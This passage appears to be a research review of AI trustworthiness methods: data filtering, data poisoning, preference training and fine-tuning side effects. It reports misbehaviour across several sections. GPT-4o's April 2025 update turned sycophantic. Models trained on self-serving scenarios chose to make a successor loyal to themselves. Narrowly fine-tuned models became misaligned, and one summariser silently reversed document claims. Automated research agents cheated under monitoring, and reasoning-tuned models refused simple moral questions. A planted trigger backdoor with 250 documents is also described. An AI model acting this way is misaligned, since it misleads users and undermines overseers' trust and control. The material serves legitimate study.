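Counting citations instead of papers reverses the order of companies and universities. After the adjustment for authorship, universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, and companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations. However, the citation data was incomplete. Strauss and colleagues noticed that it lacked OpenAI's paper by Ouyang and co-authors on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They had an earlier version, but without a citation count. Including the paper would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709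 citations by nearly three-quarters.

### Starting from methods that need no training

Safety is far more prominent in a third count. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 papers on methods that change a model's behaviour without the usual training calculations, for example by adding a reminder to the prompt. It reports that 22 of the 27 aim to reduce unsafe output or to resist jailbreaks, which are requests meant to make a model break its own rules.

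Their table of the papers gives 23. In it, 8 papers address truthfulness and 2 address bias, and some address more than one goal. They didn't record explainability as a goal.

Safety is therefore a goal of more than four-fifths of these papers, but of only one row in twenty in the 2025 review. Part of the difference comes from the subject, since methods that change what a model writes are more likely to target harmful output than to explain an answer. The rest comes from how each group found its papers and what it counted.

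### Why the counts disagree

Suppose an arXiv preprint reports that a reminder at the end of each prompt makes a model refuse more jailbreaks. Its abstract uses the words "safety" and "attacks" but never mentions trust or ethics.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues would not have found this paper, because it is a preprint. Even if a journal had published it, they would have read it closely only if its abstract contained a "trust" word. If they had read it closely, it would have added one mention to their count for prompt engineering. Strauss and colleagues would have counted it as half a paper, since half its authors are at Stanford, and probably filed it under privacy and security, which records the topic but not the technique. Si and colleagues could have included the whole paper, with jailbreaks as its goal.

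Strauss and colleagues chose influential American institutions, so the shares they report may not hold for research elsewhere. In the Web of Science set, the United States accounted for 30 per cent of the papers and China for 10 per cent.

For these reasons, it would be a mistake to average the counts or treat one as a correction of another. A share of papers by topic would be of little use to an application builder looking for a particular technique, and a research funder looking for neglected risks would learn little from the number of papers that mention fine-tuning. All three samples also stop in the first half of 2025, so they leave out more than a year of work in a field where most papers are recent.

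### Frequency, effectiveness and use

A count of mentions gives every paper equal weight. If a researcher fine-tunes a model and finds that it becomes less reliable, the paper still adds one to the count for fine-tuning. A paper that only suggests a technique counts as much as one that tests it on thousands of questions.

Researchers also tend to study what they can easily do. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ranks first because ChatGPT, a fine-tuned model, succeeded, and because good documentation and online services let anyone fine-tune a model. This plausibly explains why so many papers discuss fine-tuning, but it gives the benefits firm no reason to expect that fine-tuning will reduce wrong answers about housing support.

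Even a count of only successful experiments would be hard to interpret, because experiments run under different conditions don't necessarily confirm the same result. Si and colleagues found that the papers in their sample used different sets of test questions, some built around harmful content and others including copyright violations. Some papers measured usefulness with multiple-choice questions, while others had a language model judge open-ended answers. About half tested their methods only on small models.

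How often the literature mentions a strategy is also a poor guide to whether companies use it. Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation as widely deployed, but found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. RLHF is a standard step in making chat assistants, but the 2025 review drew this strategy from only two of its 68 papers. Companies also don't publish everything they know. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite a press report that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Companies also rarely share records of how people use their products and where those products fail.

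Conversely, most companies that build on rented models can't use many of the methods that researchers study. Si and colleagues classify 20 of their 27 papers as describing methods that work only on models whose weights are public. That leaves the benefits firm with the methods in the other seven, which change only the text that goes into the model.

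## Choosing and filtering the pre-training data

In their list, Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues cite a single survey to support data curation (choosing and cleaning the text that a model learns from). In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested it by training models from scratch on different versions of the same data. They found that removing text works well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but that removing offensive text can make a model harder to correct later.

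A developer typically chooses its sources, removes duplicates and personal data, filters out harmful or unreliable text, adjusts the mix of data and records what it did. The order varies, and some steps happen more than once.

### Sources, duplicates and personal data

The developer first chooses websites, books and databases, and checks whether it may use them by reading their licences and terms of use and looking for notices that forbid copying for AI training. Good sources make the model more reliable, and the rights check supports accountability because the developer can later show where its text came from. Both steps can also narrow the collection. For example, if publishers of current legal commentary refuse permission while old forum posts stay free to copy, the model will learn about housing support more from the forum posts than from the commentary.

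The next step is to remove duplicates. A program can find exact copies by comparing short fingerprints computed from each document, and near-copies by counting the word sequences that two documents share. Removing duplicates helps protect privacy, because a model is more likely to memorise and recite a passage that appears many times in its training data. It also improves reliability, because a mistake copied across 500 websites would otherwise count 500 times in training. But two editions of a benefit regulation may differ only in the earnings limit, and a program that treats them as near-copies could discard the current one.

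Developers remove personal data using patterns that match text such as email addresses and identity numbers, and classifiers that detect names. These filters can remove too much. For example, a pattern for phone numbers will also delete a council's public helpline. A classifier trained mostly on English names may miss other names, which would leave the people who have them less protected.

Differential privacy is a stronger and optional measure, which acts on the training itself. In its strictest form, it requires that for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible trained models,

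P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

In differential privacy, the smaller ε is, the less anyone can infer from the model about whether a particular document was in the collection. With ε at 0.5, adding or removing one document can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 1.65. If the collection contains ten copies of a claimant's letter, the limit for all ten together is e^5, or about 148, which is one more reason to remove duplicates before training. Developers approximate differential privacy by limiting how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise to each adjustment. The noise reduces accuracy, probably most for facts that few documents contain.

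### Where to set a filter

A filter for harmful text usually gives each document a score, and the developer removes every document that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also removes more useful text.

| Threshold | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Useful removed | Useful kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,970 | 987,030 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 14,850 | 975,150 |
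| 0.01 | 9,800 | 200 | 49,500 | 940,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes about 6 useful documents for each extra harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.01 removes about 43 useful documents for each extra harmful one. The second step is worth taking only if missing one harmful document does more damage than losing 43 useful ones, which depends on the type of harm.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model by filtering its training data. They kept any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, and a small classifier then scored the rest. The list caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a test set, but more than half of what it flagged there was harmless. The test set was heavy in scientific papers and in web pages that the list had already flagged,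 so the error rate on ordinary text would differ. The terms included "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so the list alone would reject a public health leaflet that used both.

The two-stage filter removed much more data at a lower threshold. The last stage of their training used about 89 million documents of higher average quality. The filter removed 1.8 million of these (2 per cent) at a threshold of 0.5, and 4.4 million (5 per cent) at 0.0105, the threshold they preferred. Using the list without the classifier removed 8.3 million (9.4 per cent).

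### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They replaced the removed documents so that every model was trained on the same amount of text. They measured the target knowledge with a public set of harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Three other models could answer 32 per cent of the questions from the answer options alone, so the researchers dropped those questions from their multiple-choice test.

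The unfiltered model got 43 per cent of the remaining multiple-choice questions right, and the model with the strictest filter got 35 per cent. In a harder test, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36 and 24 per cent, and guessing would give 25. Using the classifier in the last training stage, instead of the stricter list alone, removed less text and barely changed the average over the two tests (30.4 per cent against 29.9). It raised the average on four tests of general ability from 55.5 to 57.9 per cent, although most of that gain came from a single test.

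When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the relevant papers, more than ten times as many as safeguards added in post-training had withstood. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

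Filtering failed when the researchers included the relevant passage in the request, because the models could read it and answer. Circuit breaking helped in that case, but none of the defenses they tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages. The benefits firm relies on the same ability to answer from supplied text when it provides the regulations.

### Poisoned documents

O'Brien and colleagues' filter could miss a few target documents and still work, presumably because a model needs many documents to learn a subject. Data poisoning may need far fewer. In this kind of attack, someone plants documents in the training data to make the model behave differently, often only when a particular trigger phrase appears.

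Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to plant a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

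Gibberish is a mild harm, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Still, a developer cannot dismiss the risk on the grounds that suspicious text is a tiny share of its data. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem either, because a poisoned model can behave normally until the trigger appears. Checking sources and recording where each document came from therefore serve robustness as well as accountability. (An attacker can also plant text in the documents that a finished assistant retrieves, which is a separate problem.)

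### Removing toxic text

Filtering out abusive language has had mixed results for years. Such language is more diffuse than dangerous knowledge, which consists of specific facts. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognising it. Quality filters, by contrast, improved performance even when they removed over 10 per cent of the data.

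Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied what happens after a developer corrects such a model. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan posts in the training data ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. They trained each version twice, then tried several corrections and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

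| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering the model's intermediate calculations away from toxicity can make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering of the clean-data model raised its average prediction loss from 2.60 to 2.88 and gave a toxicity score of 19.8. Weak steering of the toxic-data model gave a lower toxicity score, 16.3, and raised the loss only from 2.62 to 2.65.

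Li and colleagues think that a model trained on enough toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so correcting it disturbs everything else less. To support this, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal calculations. The probes separated toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model whose training data included toxic text. With steering, the benefit peaked when 10 per cent of the training data was toxic. That figure is specific to small models and an extreme source of toxic text, and the researchers advise developers to find the best proportion for their own models.

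Probes had already suggested that such concepts form early. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 360 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of a model with 7 billion weights. Early in training, probes could distinguish, for example, true statements from false ones and toxic text from harmless text. This shows that the model contains the information, but not that it acts on it. For robustness, the probe detected sentences with randomly altered capitalization, which doesn't show that the model performs well on such sentences.

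There are other ways to use harmful text than keeping or deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and had a language model turn risky pages into explanations of why the content is harmful. From the worst pages they made dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and moral lessons based on those dialogues. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights, gave them post-training for safety, and then trained them further on school mathematics, because such harmless training is known to erode safeguards. Finally, they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

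- 38.8 per cent with the raw web text;
- 43.8 per cent with only the pages scored 0;
- 33.6 per cent with rewritten pages added;
- 25.1 per cent with refusals added as well;
- 20.0 per cent with moral lessons too.

Marking unsafe passages with a special tag during pre-training reduced the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training to about 8 per cent. Before the mathematics training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, so a test at that point would not have shown the differences between them.

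Rewriting can damage reliability. In the example Maini and colleagues print, a caption about a 1920 lynching in Duluth becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The child describes people hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention, and the printed part of the conversation omits the town and the year. Safer models may also refuse too often. Maini and colleagues acknowledge a modest effect of this kind in their introduction, but they found no such effect when they tested 300 harmless requests.

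### Adjusting the mix

After filtering, the developer decides how much of each source to use, and may repeat some text or save the best for the end of training. This can make the model more reliable on chosen subjects but weaken it on whatever gets a smaller share. O'Brien and colleagues took 23 per cent of the tokens in their last training stage from academic papers and 7 per cent from Wikipedia, far more than in a plain sample of the web.

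Small changes to the mix of training data can have large effects on behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up bad behaviour from text about badly behaved AI, such as science fiction and research on deceptive systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on unfiltered text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of which served the AI at people's expense, for instance by secretly making its successor loyal to itself.

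The unfiltered model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, the filtered one 31 per cent, the one with extra bad examples 51 per cent and the one with good examples 9 per cent. The artificial documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so the researchers also tested the models on questions for which they had written no documents. The good examples still helped (6 per cent against 40), but the bad examples made no difference.

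After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples. Adding those examples lowered average performance on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when they were added. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

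### Whether the results conflict

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering works, while Li and colleagues found that toxic text helps. The two results are mostly compatible because the first concerns precise facts and the second concerns a tendency. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing them leaves a gap that is hard to fill. They also suggest that a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness from general text even after filtering, because it needs no precise knowledge, and that the filtered model will have seen fewer examples from which to learn what to avoid.

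The results also depend on when the researchers tested the models. In Li and colleagues' study, toxic data made the model worse before correction, as supporters of filtering would expect, and the advantage appeared only afterwards. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after post-training, the model trained with extra bad examples chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered one. But when they added bad examples only late in base training, the harm could persist after post-training. Maini and colleagues' result for safe pages alone is harder to interpret, because keeping only those pages also narrows the range of subjects.

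It is not yet known whether toxic text still helps in models of commercial size, which receive much more extensive post-training. For now, the evidence favours deleting documents that teach dangerous methods, and rewriting or labelling offensive text instead of deleting it. Keeping raw toxic text is riskier for a developer that publishes its weights, because other people may use the model without the correction.

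### Records, and what others can ask for

A useful record lists each source and its collection date, the basis for using it, the version and threshold of every filter, and how much each filter removed. This record supports transparency and accountability, and lets a developer trace a bad answer or a poisoned document to its origin. Publishing everything can be risky, however. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out because the collection could help people who want to cause harm.

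Only the model developer can curate the pre-training data, and deleting a document after training does not change the model's weights. Retraining from scratch is expensive even at a small scale. O'Brien and colleagues, who did not aim for competitive performance, needed about five days on 128 specialised chips to train each model, and their computing contract for all the models was $476,000. A firm that holds a model's weights could add good examples, which Tice and colleagues found effective even in the last 1 per cent of base training, but it could not remove documents the model has already been trained on. The benefits firm rents its model, so it can do neither.

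The firm and the council can ask for information. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by mid-2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they checked the result. Maini and colleagues propose a standard report card for training data, with the spread of safety scores in a sample and the frequency of several kinds of harmful content per million tokens. EU law already requires some developers to publish a summary of their training content. A buyer could ask for more:

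- which kinds of source and which languages the collection covers, and when it ends;
- how the developer handled duplicates and personal data, and whether it tested the model for reciting private text;
- what each filter removed, and how much of a hand-checked sample of the removed text was useful;
- what changed in the data since the previous version of the model.

The answers would help the firm decide what to test. If the collection ends in autumn, the firm should start with the rules that changed in April. If a filter removed many pages about drugs or violence, the firm should test questions from claimants who are recovering from addiction or have left an abusive partner.

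## Fine-tuning and learning from human preferences

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then train the model on people's comparisons between answers. Both methods are good at producing whatever behavior the training data reward, but the data often reward behavior nobody intended, such as agreeing with the user. Training for one quality can also damage others that nobody is measuring.

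### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, people or existing models write good answers to a set of requests. The training program then applies the same penalty as in pre-training, but counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than requests. The loss for one example is

loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where x is the request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer.

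This loss does not measure whether an answer is true. If the example answer contains an earnings limit, the loss penalizes the model no more for assigning a low probability to a correct digit than for assigning the same probability to an adjective. If a firm fine-tuned its benefits assistant on 5,000 old replies from case workers, the model would learn to write like those case workers, including those whose information was out of date. SFT also shows the model only what to imitate, so it gives no direct information about which plausible answers are bad.

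### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this in three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
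3. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that get high scores.

The second step normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice.

Suppose a case worker asks whether a claimant who rents from a relative can get housing support. Answer A says that it depends on the tenancy and lists what to check, and answer B just says yes. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) about 1.22, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 3.32 / 4.54, or 73 per cent. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is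 1.31, and training narrows the gap by more. The formula doesn't include the rater's reason, so someone who picked B because it was shorter moves the scores as much as someone who picked it after checking the regulations.

In the third step, the developer adjusts the assistant to maximise

average of { r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] } + γ × average of ln π(z)

Here y is the assistant's answer to request x, π is the probability the assistant currently gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it after SFT. The first term is the reward. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the assistant for drifting from the SFT model. The third, weighted by γ, rewards it for still predicting ordinary pre-training text z, though some developers leave this term out.

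The drift penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation. It was trained on a limited range of answers, and an assistant that moves far outside that range may produce text that scores well for no good reason. A simple example without the third term shows the effect of β. Suppose only answers A and B are possible, the starting model writes each half the time, and A scores 1 point higher. The objective is then greatest when the odds of A against B are exp(1/β) to 1. The assistant would write A 73 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 88 per cent with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1. A low β can therefore turn a modest preference among raters into a near-certainty in the product.

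### Variants

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Without its third term, the objective above has an exact solution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Turning this around expresses the reward through the assistant's own probabilities, and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each comparison:

loss = −ln σ{ β ln[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] }

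where y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured from the starting model. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same choices and inherits the same mistakes.

Developers can also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them, which replaces some of the human ratings. A related method uses a program to check answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones. Developers combine several of these methods. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave.

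### Whether preference training makes a model more trustworthy

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this stage by stage on three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights) and Llama-7B. The preference data came from Anthropic's public collection of conversations, in which raters had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 comparisons. Starting from each fine-tuned model, they then trained one version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and another with DPO. The reward model for PPO matched the raters' choices in 69 per cent of comparisons not used in its training.

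| Attribute | Test | Average change after PPO or DPO | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of about 1,200 provocative sentence openings | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotyping | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements about 24 groups | Up 150 per cent | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Failure to call 983 wrong actions wrong | Down from 56.8 per cent to 38.3 (PPO) and 40.3 (DPO) | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
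| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | Accuracy down 25 per cent | SFT |
| Privacy | 1,800 requests for details that the user had just called private | Leaks up 12 per cent | PPO and DPO |

SFT made the models more toxic because it trained them to imitate the preferred answers, 5.7 per cent of which were highly toxic. Training on the comparisons then reduced toxicity because a larger share of the rejected answers, 8.6 per cent, were highly toxic.

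The only clear improvement, on the ethics test, may reflect a greater tendency to say yes rather than better ethical judgment. Both the stereotyping and ethics tests asked for a yes or a no. "Yes" was the biased answer in the stereotyping test, but it was always correct in the ethics test, because every action in it was wrong. A model that had learned to say yes more often would do worse on the first and better on the second, which is the pattern in the table. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they apply this only to the stereotyping result. Including some harmless actions in the ethics test would have shown whether the models could tell right from wrong or were just saying yes more often.

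They also estimated how much each training example contributed to each change and proposed removing the worst examples, but they didn't retrain a model to test this.

These models are small and old, and the raters were not asked specifically about truthfulness or privacy, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current commercial assistant would behave. But more recent experiments have found the same kind of problem in newer models.

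Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* whether models summarise a document accurately when it contradicts what they learned in training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which was acceptable in one version and false or offensive in the other. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, with a separate disclaimer if necessary. Every model with full post-training was less faithful to the objectionable version, by up to 32 percentage points.

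For two model families, the researchers could test the versions saved between stages. In the 70-billion-weight Tulu-3 model, the gap was 4.2 points after SFT and 31.2 after DPO. On documents about health, science and social groups, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 to 36.3 per cent. In 46.9 per cent of cases, the model reversed the document's claim without indicating the change. Later training with checkable rewards only partly corrected this. A separate run without safety examples still produced a gap of 8.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 11.5, so those examples were not the whole cause.

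Summarising false claims is an artificial test, but it matters to the council because a claimant's letter may contain an implausible medical account or an offensive accusation. The case worker needs to know what the letter actually says.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied the effects of training a finished assistant further to reason step by step. SFT on worked reasoning did the most harm. Average toxicity rose from 17.7 to 41.9 per cent, and was still 40.9 per cent when the models were explicitly told to avoid toxic language. The models also refused 83 per cent of simple moral questions, compared with 0.5 per cent before. Reinforcement learning raised toxicity less, to 31.4 per cent, but increased stereotyping more than SFT did. When prompts encouraged the models to reveal personal details, SFT reduced leaks, but only from 96.5 to 88.2 per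 cent.

The three studies used different models, data and tests, so they don't give a general rate of damage. All three show that a gain in one attribute is no evidence about the others, so a model developer who reports better reasoning or higher ratings hasn't shown that the model is still as truthful as before.

### Rewarding agreement

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their choices can become sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or endorses their mistakes.

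This happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, and by Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

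The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a claimant asks whether she can ignore a letter from the council. A correct but unwelcome answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' clicks, while an agreeable answer scores 0.4 and 1.0. If clicks have a weight of 20 per cent, the correct answer scores 0.84 overall and the agreeable one 0.52. At 50 per cent, the correct answer scores 0.60 and the agreeable one 0.70.

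OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect of a model trained to please them. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the model anyway. It has since promised to add such a test and to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials go well.

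This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

A firm that fine-tunes a model on one task may unexpectedly change its behavior on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, it gave violent or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

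In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. When one sentence began with a betrayal of trust, a DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a threat at gunpoint.

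The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The original figures also overstated how common it was. Betley and colleagues' best-known result, a 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers, came from eight questions they chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

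Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task before they went wrong. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided any statistically significant harm and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, it kept 75 and 87 per cent.

Fine-tuning can make smaller models misaligned too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including bad advice and insecure code, and found no clear relation between a model's size and how misaligned it became. The worst-affected model had only 14 billion weights, although some of its apparent misalignment may have been a loss of ability. One with 27 billion hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only some of its components. Their largest model had 70 billion weights,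 so they didn't test the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect most consistently.

Their more useful finding is that the eight original questions can miss harmful changes in a model's behaviour. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and expressed each change as a share of the room left to get worse. For example, a shift of 0.31 would take a model that already behaved deceptively in 60 per cent of tests to about 72 per cent. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or faulty mathematics scored zero on average on the original questions, yet the code had shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics had shifted deception by 0.31. Control models trained on good answers to the same requests hardly changed, so the content of the answers caused the shifts, rather than fine-tuning itself.

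Some researchers doubt that the effect reflects a deep change in the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this apparent repair depended largely on the length of the responses. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about repair, having found low misalignment after most of its second rounds of fine-tuning on good data.

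A repaired model may still misbehave in conditions that the tests don't cover. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but it reappeared with particular kinds of prompt. Early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed it in another. Good pre-training data don't seem to prevent it either. The same paper notes that all four of Tice and colleagues' models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one whose extra documents showed AI behaving well.

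The benefits firm has no reason to train on insecure code, but its training data could include bad advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Those examples were deliberately bad, whereas old case-work replies with an occasional error would contain much less bad advice. The experiments don't establish how much is too much, but it would still be sensible to check the replies before training on them.

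### Automated researchers

If post-training can cause such failures, it can also reduce them, provided someone finds the right data and method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this search to AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. (Anthropic supported the work, and Kirchner is employed there. An earlier system, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026), had automated fine-tuning against sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks.)

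The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in documents), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their scores and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test questions, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general ability.

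The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. For example, a model that improves from 60 to 94 per cent closes 85 per cent of its gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so they could not succeed by specialising in one test.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a further test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all comparisons, they also carried over to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure. Most methods trained the model on a selection of its own answers. To reduce sycophancy, for instance, nearly all of them had the model produce answers that didn't give way to the user, then fine-tuned it on those answers.

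Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. But each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the automated researchers' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

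In a further trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 training examples, they raised its score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent, close to the released version's 72 per cent. The early version had already received some training in good behaviour. The agents also optimised for the same kind of conversation used to measure the score, so the result is weak evidence about other failures.

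Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored better by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Monitoring might have missed more cheating by an agent that tried harder to avoid detection.

The main limitation is that the agents could improve only what a test already measured, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it needed one. Chen and colleagues measured general ability only with knowledge questions, mathematics and instruction-following, and didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive later training.

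### What an application builder can do

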